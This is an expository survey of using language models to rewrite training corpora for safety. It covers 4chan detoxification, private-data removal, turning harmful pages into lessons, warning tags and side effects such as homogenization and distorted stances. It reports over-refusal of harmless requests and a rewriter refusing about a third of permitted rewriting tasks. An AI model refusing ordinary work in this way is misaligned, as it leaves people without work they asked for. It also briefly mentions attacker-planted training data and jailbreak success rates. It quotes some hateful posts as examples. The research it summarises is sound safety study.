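# Side effects of using language models to rewrite training data for safety

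## What it means to rewrite a training corpus for safety

A language model learns from a large body of text called its training corpus, which usually contains material the developer would prefer the model not to learn, such as abuse, threats, instructions for crimes, and private details about real people. One way to deal with this material is to rewrite it. A language model, called the rewriter, produces a new version of a source document without the harmful part, and the developer trains on that version instead of the original. Developers can also rewrite the text that accompanies images, because models that handle images learn partly from that text.

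### Pretraining, fine-tuning and harmful text

Developers build a language model in two main stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This stage provides most of the model's knowledge of language and the world. Fine-tuning is shorter and trains the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, often follows. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, describes pretraining on 25 trillion tokens, followed by fine-tuning on chats, reasoning and tool use, and then reinforcement learning.

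Most safety work has gone into the later stages of training. The argument for starting earlier is that later training may hide what a model learned in pretraining without removing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) cite attacks that draw harmful output from models after safety training, and research on "unlearning" which suggests that unsafe knowledge is very hard to remove once a model has it. They were proposing a solution, so they had reason to stress the problem. There is also direct experimental evidence that the content of a corpus shapes a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on differing amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned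 answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not erase them. Anthropic found something similar with its Claude models, where documents about the principles it sets for Claude improved behaviour in tests that did not resemble those documents.

### Delete, tag, rewrite or start afresh

The simplest way to handle a harmful document is to delete it, and this is still common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that remove sexual content from the pretraining corpus and scrub sensitive personal information. But deletion also removes useful content. Filters can flag a newspaper account of a lynching or a doctor's description of an overdose as harmful, and a model trained without such documents learns less about history and medicine.

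Tagging leaves the original text unchanged and inserts a special marker to flag the harmful passage. The model learns to associate the marker with that kind of text, so when it later generates an answer, the developer can steer it away from continuations that make the marker likely. No content is lost, but the model still learns the harmful text word for word.

Rewriting is meant to remove harmful content from documents while keeping their information. It takes more computation than either of the other two methods because a model has to generate a new version of every document. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) estimate that rewriting takes, at worst, about a third of the computation of a full training run on the same data, though smaller rewriting models reduce this and a developer can reuse the finished corpus.

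The remaining option is to generate a corpus from scratch. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) separates "web rephrasing", which starts from an existing page, from textbook-style text that a model writes without one. Jiang and colleagues make the same distinction and call the first kind "grounded". They prefer it because a model that invents documents keeps repeating the forms it has seen most often, while a model that rewrites real pages can keep some of their variety.

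In practice, the line between rewriting text and generating new text is blurred. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from only 58,698 Wikipedia articles, with each passage expanded a hundredfold into questions, answers and exercises. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes something closer to rewriting. Claude Sonnet 5 recast 934 cases from research papers as prose meant to influence a model's values, with a record linking each document to its paper. Both corpora have sources, but they differ in how tightly the source constrains the output, and one can try to specify that constraint.

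### The formal setup

Jiang and colleagues state the problem with three ingredients. The rewriter g takes a source document x and produces a rewrite y. A test h returns 1 if a document meets the developer's criterion (no abuse, say, or no private data) and 0 if it does not. A distance Δ(x, y) measures how far the rewrite has moved from the source. For every x in the corpus, the aim is then:

make Δ(x, y) as small as possible, subject to h(y) = 1.

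If x already passes the test, the best rewrite is x itself, at distance zero, so an ideal rewriter leaves clean documents alone. An empty page passes nearly any test for harm, and only the distance term Δ rules it out. Deletion can therefore be thought of as rewriting that ignores Δ.

The notation suggests more precision than the practice has. Jiang and colleagues study the simple case in which g is a language model with a prompt, so the minimisation is a request in the prompt and not a calculation. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which is about removing text that an attacker has planted in training data, spells out what such a rewriter does. The probability of a rewrite y with T tokens is a product,

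π(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

where each factor is the probability that the rewriter gives to the next token, given the source and whatever it has written so far. The source influences every token, but every token comes out of the rewriter's own distribution, including the tokens in sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

There is a second difficulty, which a better rewriter would not remove: h and Δ can pull against each other. Take an invented sentence about an invented people:

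"Those filthy Marlovians poisoned the well at Tarn in 1911, and they'd do it again."

Here are three rewrites.

1. "The Marlovians poisoned the well at Tarn in 1911, and they would do it again."
2. "People in Tarn accused some Marlovians of poisoning the well in 1911."
3. "In 1911 a rumour blamed the Marlovians for a poisoned well at Tarn. Rumours of this kind have often led to violence against minorities, and readers should treat them with caution."

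The first rewrite stays very close to the source. It passes a test for abusive words but fails a test for hostile claims about a whole people, because the hostility was not only in the word "filthy". The second passes both tests, but the source states that the poisoning happened and the rewrite states only that someone alleged it, a change for which the rewriter had no evidence. The third would pass almost any safety test but is the furthest from the source, because it adds a rumour, some general history and some advice.

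So when the harm is part of what the source says, a stricter test requires a rewrite that is further from the source. The choice of distance measure also matters a good deal. Counting shared words puts the second rewrite fairly close to the source, although it has changed a statement of fact into an allegation. Δ should measure fidelity, the degree to which a rewrite keeps what the source says and adds nothing apart from the intended change, but the setup doesn't include a formula for it.

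### Four kinds of rewriting

Developers and researchers have settled on different points along this trade-off, and four kinds of rewriting recur:

- Detoxifying paraphrase removes abusive language and aims to keep the rest of the meaning, as in the first rewrite above; Jiang and colleagues test it on toxic conversations.
- Recontextualization puts the harmful material inside an explanation, a warning or a lesson, as in the third; it is the main method of *Safety Pretraining*.
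- Constitution-guided rewriting gives the rewriter a written list of principles, a constitution, to apply to each document.
- Recaptioning replaces or supplements the text that came with an image with a caption written by a model.

The constitution in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is a broad example of such a list. It sets out the values that pretraining data should affirm and protect, in six domains: dignity, safety, honesty, relational ethics, wellbeing and governance. With this list, h tests whether a document affirms and protects those values, so a document that contains no abuse can still fail.

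### From saving compute to safety

Web rephrasing began as a response to a shortage of good training text, not as a safety measure. Larger models need proportionally more text, good text is limited, and repeating the same text more than about four times brings little further benefit. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). The researchers had Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, paraphrase web pages in one of four styles: very simple, Wikipedia-like, terse and difficult, or question-and-answer. They capped each piece at 300 tokens because they had noticed that longer rewrites often lost information, and they mixed the results with real web text.

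Pretraining was about three times faster, and at equal compute, the models' accuracy on 13 question-answering tasks rose by more than two percent. The reason for choosing a small rewriter was that the source text already contains the facts, so the rewriter only has to change the style. This reasoning has shaped much of the later work.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, then applied rewriting to pages that quality filters would discard. They prompted a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to work out what a page was for and write a better version. Adding the best rewrites to the best raw text improved average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on model size. About 82% of the added texts came from pages that the filters would have discarded. WRAP restricted rewriting to style, but here the rewriter also draws on its own knowledge and reasoning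 to fill out the page.

The same method can easily be extended to pages that a filter discards because they are harmful. WRAP and *Safety Pretraining* share a first author, Pratyush Maini. *Safety Pretraining* cites WRAP for its rephrasing method but changes the instruction from improving the style to explaining the danger. *Generative Data Refinement* also came to safety through the need for more training data, in this case the large stock of user-generated text that developers avoid because it is full of private and toxic material. More recently, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a rewriter fine-tuned from Llama3-8B-Instruct specifically for experiments on unsafe pretraining documents.

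### Who rewrites at scale

Rewriting training data to improve its quality and increase its quantity is now common. A small experiment in *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the appeal. The team trained an early version of the model on the same encyclopaedic text in three ways. Ten passes over the raw text gave 23.76% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Ten passes over a single rephrasing gave 27.39%, and one pass over ten different rephrasings gave 28.94%. The team checks rewrites against their sources and rephrases each of its other large knowledge corpora at most twice. It lists factual accuracy, hallucination and unintended toxicity among the method's unsolved problems.

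The amount of rewritten text has grown quickly. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rephrase medium-to-high-quality web pages, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, using methods that build on *BeyondWeb* (2025), an earlier rephrasing system. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), web pages, some filtered and some synthetic, are the largest component of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run, making up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second. The rewritten share must be smaller than these percentages.

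Developers also reuse text that other companies' models have rewritten. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model that takes most of its web data from NVIDIA's released collections. Its training data repeats the synthetic portions several times and leaves out the large pools of medium-quality pages. Part of that synthetic text came from Qwen, so the model learned from phrasing that a third company's model produced and NVIDIA distributed.

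None of these reports presents its rephrasing as a way to make harmful text safe. Public evidence suggests that rewriting for safety is still mainly a research method. The largest example is the 100-billion-token corpus from *Safety Pretraining*, and the resulting model has only 1.7 billion parameters. The production systems are still relevant here because a rewriter changes a corpus whatever the developer's purpose.

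### Four side effects

The side effects of rewriting are most visible in the corpus as a whole. Rewriting changes how often kinds of content, style and wording occur (distribution shift) and tends to make documents resemble one another (homogenization). The losses are likely to fall on the long tail, the many facts, words and styles that are each rare but together make up much of a corpus. If a rewriter turns all ten thousand angry forum posts in a corpus into clear, courteous paragraphs, a reader could approve every paragraph without noticing that the corpus no longer contains any angry forum posts.

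A rewriter also adds judgements about what is harmful, which claims need a warning and which facts to present as allegations. The second rewrite of the Tarn sentence turns a fact into an allegation by adding "accused", but it reads so naturally that only someone with the source could tell the word was added. Even then, readers may disagree about whether the change is a correction or a distortion, depending on whether they share the judgement behind it.

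Through subliminal learning, a model can acquire a trait of the model that wrote its training data even though the data do not mention the trait, so even careful reading of the data would not reveal it. The last of the four, model collapse, is a loss of quality or variety that builds up as successive generations of models train on the output of other models. It may not be detectable in any one generation, let alone in one document.

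The formal setup does not protect against most of this. The test h examines one rewrite at a time, and the distance Δ compares one rewrite with its source, so neither measures variety across the corpus or detects a hidden trait that appears only in the trained model. Using a better rewriter is not a reliable fix either. *BeyondWeb* compared several families of rephrasing models and found that the quality of the rephraser did not predict the quality of the data it produced.

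## Rewriting to remove toxic and private content

Detoxifying paraphrase comes from content moderation, where a platform might want to keep a user's post but remove the insults. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a recent round of a shared competition on this task, covering 15 languages. Each system had to paraphrase toxic sentences in a neutral tone while preserving their meaning. Rewriting training data is harder, because nobody reads most of the rewrites and another model learns from whatever the rewriter changes. Google DeepMind's *Generative Data Refinement* tests rewriting training data that contains abuse or private information.

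### A hundred thousand exchanges from 4chan

Jiang and colleagues took their toxic text from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for racist, sexist and obscene posts. They randomly sampled 100,000 discussions from a public scrape and took a message and a reply to it from each one. They then prompted Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, to find any true facts about the world in each pair, turn each fact into a question with a short answer, and rewrite both messages in neutral language. They told the model to keep the facts and as much other detail as possible in the rewrite, and to add no opinions, judgements or commentary.

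In one exchange about engines, the first poster writes that the best electric motors "do not hold a candle to diesel" for torque, though they might in a few years. The second insults the others and tells them to study the theory. The rewrite removes the insults, as intended. The first message becomes a plain comparison of the two kinds of motor, and the second becomes a polite disagreement that suggests further reading. But the new first message also states that the technology "is improving rapidly", when the poster only guessed that electric motors might match diesel in a few years.

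The team scored the results with Perspective, a Google service that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Mean toxicity fell from 0.19 in the original 4chan posts to 0.13 in the rewritten ones. As a baseline, 100,000 short chats that Gemini invented from scratch, on subjects such as geocaching and old printers, scored 0.14.

The drop looks small for such a source, mainly because the average includes many messages that were never very toxic. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) had GPT-4o-mini rephrase only political tweets that scored above 0.5, and the tweets' mean score fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Neither average shows how many messages remained badly abusive after rewriting, and Perspective also makes errors, notably on dialect.

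Jiang and colleagues give toxicity scores for the data, not for a model trained on it. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, do measure toxicity in trained models. They had several models rewrite their own toxic output, then trained each model to prefer the rewrite to the original. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the share of toxic responses fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training Llama on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences that people had rewritten, reduced its share only to 27.8%. However, this method uses the toxic version as a negative example, so the result may not hold for a corpus in which rewrites replace the originals.

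### What the fact quiz can show

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the rewritten posts still contained useful information. They fine-tuned a small Gemini model, Flash 8B, on the rewritten pairs and quizzed it on 5,000 of the extracted questions. It answered 92% correctly, and they conclude that rewriting preserved the information in the original posts.

The design can't support much of that conclusion. The same prompt produced both the questions and the rewrites. The model listed the facts it had noticed, then rewrote the messages under an instruction to keep them. If it missed a fact, the quiz had no question about it, so losing that fact in the rewrite didn't lower the score. There is also no result for a model trained on the raw posts, which is needed to measure how much the rewriting lost.

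Flash 8B may have been able to answer most of the questions before fine-tuning. An online summary of the paper by Jiang and colleagues gives its accuracy at that point as 88%, which would mean the rewritten posts added four percentage points. This is plausible, since the published sample questions include which restaurant serves the Grand Slam menu (Denny's) and whether California has good weather. Another is where multinational mining companies operate, and the expected answer is Africa. That answer came from a poster's prediction that a new tax would drive the companies there, which the extraction step had turned into a statement of fact.

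A second result from the same fine-tuned model is more informative. Gemini Pro 1.5, used as a judge, failed to identify 4.2% of Flash 8B's replies as AI-written before fine-tuning and 31% afterwards. So the rewritten posts keep something of the way people write on forums, but again there is no model trained on the raw posts to show how much was lost.

### Measuring variety

To test whether rewriting keeps the variety of real data, Jiang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset and computed the average ROUGE-2 score between examples, which measures how many pairs of consecutive words two texts share. The score was 0.0037 for the original posts, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the invented chats. On a map that places texts of similar meaning close together, the invented chats formed dense clusters, while the rewritten posts covered much the same area as the originals,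 evidently because the rewriter had real posts to work from.

But an average like this can miss phrases that the rewriter repeats. Two random posts on different subjects share almost no word pairs, whoever wrote them, so the score mostly reflects the range of subjects. Suppose the rewriter adds "I understand your concern" to 3% of messages. Two thirty-word messages with only that phrase in common share 3 of their 29 word pairs, an overlap of about 0.10. Both messages would contain the phrase in only about one random pair in 1,100, so the mean would rise by roughly 0.0001, which is the size of the rise in the actual data. The rise may have some other cause, but the measure can't rule out a stock phrase used thousands of times.

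Averages based on meaning have a similar weakness. Habibi and colleagues found that the average similarity between tweets hardly changed when they deleted all the toxic ones, because most of the corpus stayed the same. They also point out that removing one political side from every topic could leave the mix of topics unchanged. Neither kind of average is a good test for loss of stylistic variety.

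### Keeping the writer's stance

One published rewrite, of an argument about immigration, opens with "I understand your concern". In the source, the first poster tells another, "It's like you want to be swarmed by foreigners". The rewrite changes this to "It seems as though you are concerned about immigration", so the person accused of wanting immigration is now described as worried about it. It also makes the sarcastic reply sympathetic and drops "fake" from "fake refugees". The prompt had forbidden added commentary, and the exchange would count as a success if judged by a toxicity score.

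Rephrasing went wrong in two opposite ways in Habibi and colleagues' study of tweets. A tweet that called the prophet Muhammad a rapist and a murderer lost its accusation and became a remark that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial. Another tweet proposed putting gay people, Black people, Mexicans and others on an island together, and the rewriter updated the names of the groups but kept the proposal. The rephrased tweets had an average similarity to the originals of 0.97 out of 1, calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A text can evidently keep a similar embedding while its writer's position changes. Even so, Habibi and colleagues found that rephrasing distorted the whole body of tweets less than deletion did, though the advantage was small in topics where people mostly argue in abusive terms.

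*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 language models could detoxify Chinese sentences and dialogues without changing their emotional tone. In the paper's example, a customer complains angrily about a late delivery, and if the rewrite is too polite, the company's agent won't realise that the customer is angry. A classifier sorted the rewrites into toxic, neutral and polite. GPT-4o did best, with 67% of its rewrites neutral, 18% still toxic and 15% too polite. For the small Llama3-8B, 43% were neutral, 35% still toxic and 22% too polite. Similarity in meaning to the original text stayed between 92% and 96% for all 17 models, so that score barely reflected the differences in tone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

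Wang and colleagues began building their dataset by removing hate speech and attacks on groups, which they considered unsuitable for rewriting. Qwen-Max, a strong Chinese model, then drafted rewrites of the remaining 5,132 items, and human annotators discarded 2,856 of these as too toxic. The annotators kept 1,567 rewrites, of which they had to correct 1,085. Much of /pol/ is the kind of material that this team discarded.

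One can also train a rewriter to stay close to its source. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, fine-tuned small open models on a few good examples and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R(s, o) = λ × NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o),

where s is the source sentence, o is the rewrite, NonToxic is a classifier's estimate that the rewrite is clean, and Sim is the similarity of their embeddings. This is the trade-off between the test h and the distance Δ, written as a sum with an adjustable weight. When they raised λ from 1 to 5, the share of clean rewrites went up from 92.9% to 96.0% and similarity went down from 84.5 to 82.4. The table sets the λ = 5 model beside two earlier systems and the human rewrites in the ParaDetox test set.

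| Rewriter | Rewrites classed as non-toxic | Similarity to source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 95.5% | 77.3 |
| DetoxLLM, trained on rewrites by ChatGPT | 95.4% | 59.2 |
| YOPO, a smaller model | 82.3% | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by Yu and colleagues | 96.0% | 82.4 |

DetoxLLM removes toxicity by rewriting whole sentences but loses much of the meaning, while YOPO keeps the wording but often leaves the toxicity in. The new model improves on both. It also beats the human annotators on similarity, which may be because it captures the meaning of the sentences better or, equally, because the score is higher for rewrites that stay close to the original words.

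Yu and colleagues aimed to preserve the writer's stance, but their reward has no separate term for it, and their instructions conflict. They prompt the model to keep the original viewpoint but also to remove "politically sensitive material". In a version of the prompt with worked examples, they rewrite a specific charge, that the Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people, as "The church is full of unrighteous people."

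In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B also refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 test sentences when given five examples and no further training. When a model refuses to rewrite a document in a training corpus, the developer has to delete the document or keep it unchanged. Further training prevented most refusals, but on a different dataset, full of usernames, links and emoji, the trained Llama produced clean rewrites only 71% of the time.

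### Removing private data

Private data is in some ways easier to remove than toxic content. A model can delete a card number from a sentence without changing the writer's opinion, and it is usually clear whether the number is gone. Jiang and colleagues compared rewriting by Gemini Pro 1.5 with a commercial detection service. The service runs a separate detector for each kind of identifier and relies mostly on matching fixed patterns and trigger words.

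The test has more than 20,000 sentences and covers 108 kinds of private data. A program generated identifiers in the correct format, and Gemini wrote sentences containing them. If an identifier consisted only of digits, the same digits also appear in a harmless sentence, so only the context shows whether they are private. In one pair, 6687-7593-7744 is part of a customer's card number, and 668775937744 is the number of pen strokes in an artwork.

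Rewriting removed 99% of the private strings (a recall of 0.99), compared with 53% for the commercial service. Of the strings that rewriting changed, 80% were really private (a precision of 0.80), compared with 52% for the service. These are big differences, but the test favoured the rewriter because Gemini Pro 1.5 had written the test sentences itself, under instructions that made the private strings easy to recognise.

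The precision figure depends on how many harmless numbers the text contains. The test had about one for each private number, so a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.80 imply that the rewriter altered about a quarter of the harmless ones. In a corpus with ten harmless numbers for every private one, the same error rate would alter about two and a half harmless numbers for each identifier removed, and precision would fall below 0.3. The true error rate is probably lower, since most numbers in ordinary text are short and don't look like identifiers. But each such error leaves a false figure in a fluent sentence, and nothing in the training data marks it as false.

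In code, the same mistake can break a program. Jiang and colleagues ran the rewriter line by line over 1.2 million lines from 479 open-source projects, which human experts had labelled for private data. It agreed with the experts on individual lines far more often than the commercial service did. Many of its false alarms were harmless, such as swapping one dummy value for another, and some were private strings that the experts had missed. But in a few cases it replaced a variable with a made-up value. One line that computed a hash of a user's password now refers to a variable called abcdef, which presumably doesn't exist. Another, which should record whatever the program passes to it, now always records "12345". Jiang and colleagues describe such errors as relatively rare and note that automatic code checkers can detect them in many languages. A checker would catch the missing variable but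 may miss the second error, because that line is still valid code.

Using a smaller rewriter to save money also reduces precision. The smaller models in the comparison had recall close to Gemini Pro 1.5's but much lower precision, so they also removed a lot of text that wasn't private. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved recall. If every example contained private data, however, precision began to fall after two examples for Gemini Pro 1.5 and after eight for Flash 8B, perhaps because the examples taught the models to always remove something. Replacing half of the examples with harmless ones reversed the fall. Fine-tuning worked even better. After training on 10,000 generated sentences, Flash 8B beat Gemini Pro 1.5 on both precision and recall. The training and test sentences were generated in much the same way, so the advantage may shrink on real documents.

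The best-designed experiment in the paper tests what a model learns from anonymised data. The team used Gemini to generate 10,000 fictional companies, each with a current chief executive, whose name counted as public, and an incoming one, whose name counted as private. Because the companies are fictional, no model could have learned the names beforehand. This time the team did train a model on the raw data.

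- The model trained on raw data answered 32% of the public questions and 26% of the private ones correctly.
- The model trained on rewritten data scored 25% and 0%.
- The model trained on data from the commercial service scored 0% on both, because the service had removed every personal name, public or private.

Rewriting clearly beats blanket redaction here. Jiang and colleagues call 25% comparable to 32%, but it is a loss of more than a fifth of the public knowledge the model would otherwise have picked up. Their prompt required specific, plausible substitutes for private names rather than placeholders, so HydroMotion's incoming chief, Anya Malhotra, became Ingrid Stevens. A model that learned this corpus perfectly would score zero on the private questions by confidently giving wrong names. That protects Malhotra, but doing the same with real companies would fill a corpus with false statements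 about who runs them.

### What it costs

The estimate that rewriting takes up to a third of the computation of a training run follows from a standard approximation. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N arithmetic operations per token, and running it takes about 2N, which is a third as many if the rewriter is as large as the trained model. The estimate seems to include each token only once, but a rewriter has to both read the source and write the new version, which would bring the total closer to two thirds.

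The size of the rewriter makes more difference than either figure. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters that prepares data for a model with 80 billion needs a tenth of the computation that a rewriter as large as the model would need, or about 3% to 7% of the training run. The result for the fine-tuned Flash 8B matters because, without fine-tuning, a developer who chose the small model would save computation but the rewriter would needlessly change harmless text.

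## Turning harmful text into lessons and adding a constitution's values

Recontextualization turns an abusive forum post into a different kind of document, such as a talk for schoolchildren about why the abuse is wrong, whereas detoxification leaves it as a forum post. A model trained on the recontextualized version learns an attitude to the material along with the material itself. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues rewrote web pages this way and tested models trained on them.

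### Scoring web pages from 0 to 5

The pipeline first gives every page a safety score, which determines what happens to the page. The team wrote a scoring guide and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply it to a sample of the web.

| Score | Typical content | What the pipeline makes from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for any audience | No change |
| 1 | Mild profanity, a reference to alcohol | A lesson |
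| 2 | Minor insults, brief mentions of politics, religion or controversy | A lesson |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons or self-harm | A lesson |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to crime | A refusal dialogue and a moral lesson |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes, private details | A refusal dialogue and a moral lesson |

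For the full corpus, the team used two cheaper scorers, the open model Qwen 2.5-7B and a small classifier trained on labelled examples, and took the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Two models that the team tested but didn't use for the final scores made some odd errors. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, apparently because the article jokes about the sun. A smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens a 3 for illegal activity. The team still used Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter.

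The rewriter receives some pages that are harmful, some that only mention politics or religion, and some that have nothing wrong with them. It turns all of them into lessons about a sensitive subject.

### From web page to lesson

For pages with scores of 1 to 3, the rewriter gets a prompt chosen at random from a set of twelve. The formats include a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a conversation between two friends, and a conversation between parent and child. The parent-and-child format turned a page about a lynching postcard into a family talk about racism. The intended audience is usually middle-school children. Under these prompts, the rewriter must keep all the core ideas, explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe for someone who reads it in isolation. The last rule is hard to follow because historians often state a false belief in one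 sentence and refute it in the next, and under this rule the first sentence needs its own warning.

The team reached these prompts by trial and error. They first asked a larger Llama model to summarise the main points with some context, but it skipped critical details. They then asked for an opening disclaimer, but the results were sometimes too wordy and still left out key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. To refine the prompts further, the team compared the rewrites with model answers from GPT-4o and asked it what was missing.

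When a page scores 4 or 5, the pipeline makes little attempt to preserve it. A model invents a conversation in which one person makes a harmful request based on the page, and the other politely declines, explains why and may suggest an alternative. Llama-3.1-8B then turns the conversation into a moral lesson, written like an article on an educational website. It is prompted to focus on the ethical principle, not the particular request. After these two rewrites, often only the page's topic will remain.

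### How much the rewrites contribute

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus, then gave them all much the same chat and safety training, after which they looked similarly safe. The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. Afterwards, they used a language model as a judge to measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

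| Training corpus | Attack success rate | Change from previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| … plus rewrites of scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| … plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| … plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| … plus warning tags, with safer decoding | 8.4% | −11.6 |

The full method lowers attack success by 30.4 points compared with training on raw data. Rewriting alone lowers it from 38.8% to 33.6%, or about 17% of the total reduction. This compares rewriting harmful pages with leaving them alone. Compared with deleting them and training on only the safest subset, rewriting accounts for 10.2 of 35.4 points, or 29%. Either way, most of the improvement comes from other parts of the method. The team writes that moral education "brings the largest gain", but its 5.1-point gain is the smallest of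 the four.

These shares are only rough. The team added each ingredient on top of the earlier ones, and a different order might have divided the credit differently. The corpus for the model with rewrites also omits the pages with scores of 4 and 5, which is a second difference from the raw-data model. Each corpus has only one figure, with no repeated pretraining runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

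The most surprising result is the rise to 43.8% for the safest subset. The team explains that a model which has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models tested straight after pretraining, where the one trained only on safe data was the least safe. The two papers share several researchers and used the same datasets, so this is not an independent confirmation.

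In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a separate team at Meta (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting more directly. They split each document into 128-token chunks and rewrote only the next chunk, leaving the text before it unchanged. The model therefore trains on unsafe openings followed by safe continuations. They argue that if whole documents were rewritten, the model would never see unsafe text and so would never learn to steer away from it.

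Their rewriter also comes close to the formal setup's ideal of leaving clean text unchanged. During training, it received a reward of 1 for copying a safe chunk exactly and 0 for changing anything. For an unsafe chunk, the reward was the average of a safety score and a quality score. About 98% of the tokens in safe chunks matched the original, compared with about 63% in unsafe ones.

The team then trained two models of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, one on original chunks and one on rewritten chunks. The rewrites raised the average safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 out of 100. Writing quality hardly changed and was poor for both models, which beat a fully pretrained model of the same size in fewer than 3% of comparisons. So rewriting alone can make a model much safer, at least when the corpus consists of particularly unsafe documents and the unsafe openings are kept. But the models were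 scored right after pretraining, so the results don't show whether the benefit would last through further training on maths problems.

### What happened to the knowledge

The ablation gives little support to the usual argument for rewriting over deletion, which is that rewriting preserves knowledge. Across nine standard tests, the model trained only on the safest pages averaged 42.7%, compared with 42.8% for raw data, so deletion barely changed the average. With rewrites added, the average rose to 43.5%. But on TriviaQA, the test that depends most on remembering facts, the score was 35.2% for raw data, 34.6% for the safest pages and 33.0% with rewrites added. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if rewriting preserved facts.

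Sam and colleagues got a different result with the same kinds of data. Their model trained only on safe text scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, and the one whose training included rewrites, refusals and moral lessons from the start scored 12.7%. These scores are so far from the other study's that the test conditions must have differed, and it isn't clear which result would hold for a larger model.

### Warning tags

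The largest improvement in the ablation comes from tagging harmful pages, not rewriting them. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful pages, about once every twenty tokens, and never in safe ones. Lower and higher rates worked less well. The tagged pages keep their original wording, so the safest model in the ablation learned from harmful text as well as from lessons about it.

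To steer the model away from the marker, a decoding method called SafeBeam keeps several partial answers in progress at once and repeats four steps:

1. Extend each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, compute the probability that the marker would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates for which that probability is highest.
4. From the rest, keep the answers that the model considers most likely.

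SafeBeam compares the candidates only with one another, not with a fixed threshold for danger, so it discards half of them even when the question is harmless, such as one about gardening.

Tags work less well when they are introduced only during fine-tuning. A model with standard pretraining and tags only in fine-tuning had an attack success rate of about 30% after the maths problems, compared with about 8% for the model pretrained with tags. That gap probably overstates the effect of timing, since the first model's pretraining also seems to have lacked the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons.

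Sam and colleagues studied timing more carefully by pretraining models on 600 billion tokens and introducing the full set of interventions at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. With SafeBeam, introducing them at the start generally produced the safest model, although a later start gave better protection against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a request. With ordinary decoding, waiting until 20% or 60% was usually better. Models that started earlier were also trained on more synthetic text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The team points out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of synthetic text, so quantity can't fully explain the results.

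### Refusing harmless requests

A model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Maini and colleagues contradict themselves about it. In their introduction, they report modest losses in helpfulness from over-refusal and refer the reader to the results. In the results, after testing 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, they write that safety pretraining doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness and describe the safety-pretrained model as more helpful on such requests.

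SafeBeam may account for some of the disagreement. When Sam and colleagues tested everyday requests, starting the interventions earlier slightly reduced over-refusal with ordinary decoding but slightly increased it with SafeBeam. The introduction may be referring to the SafeBeam result.

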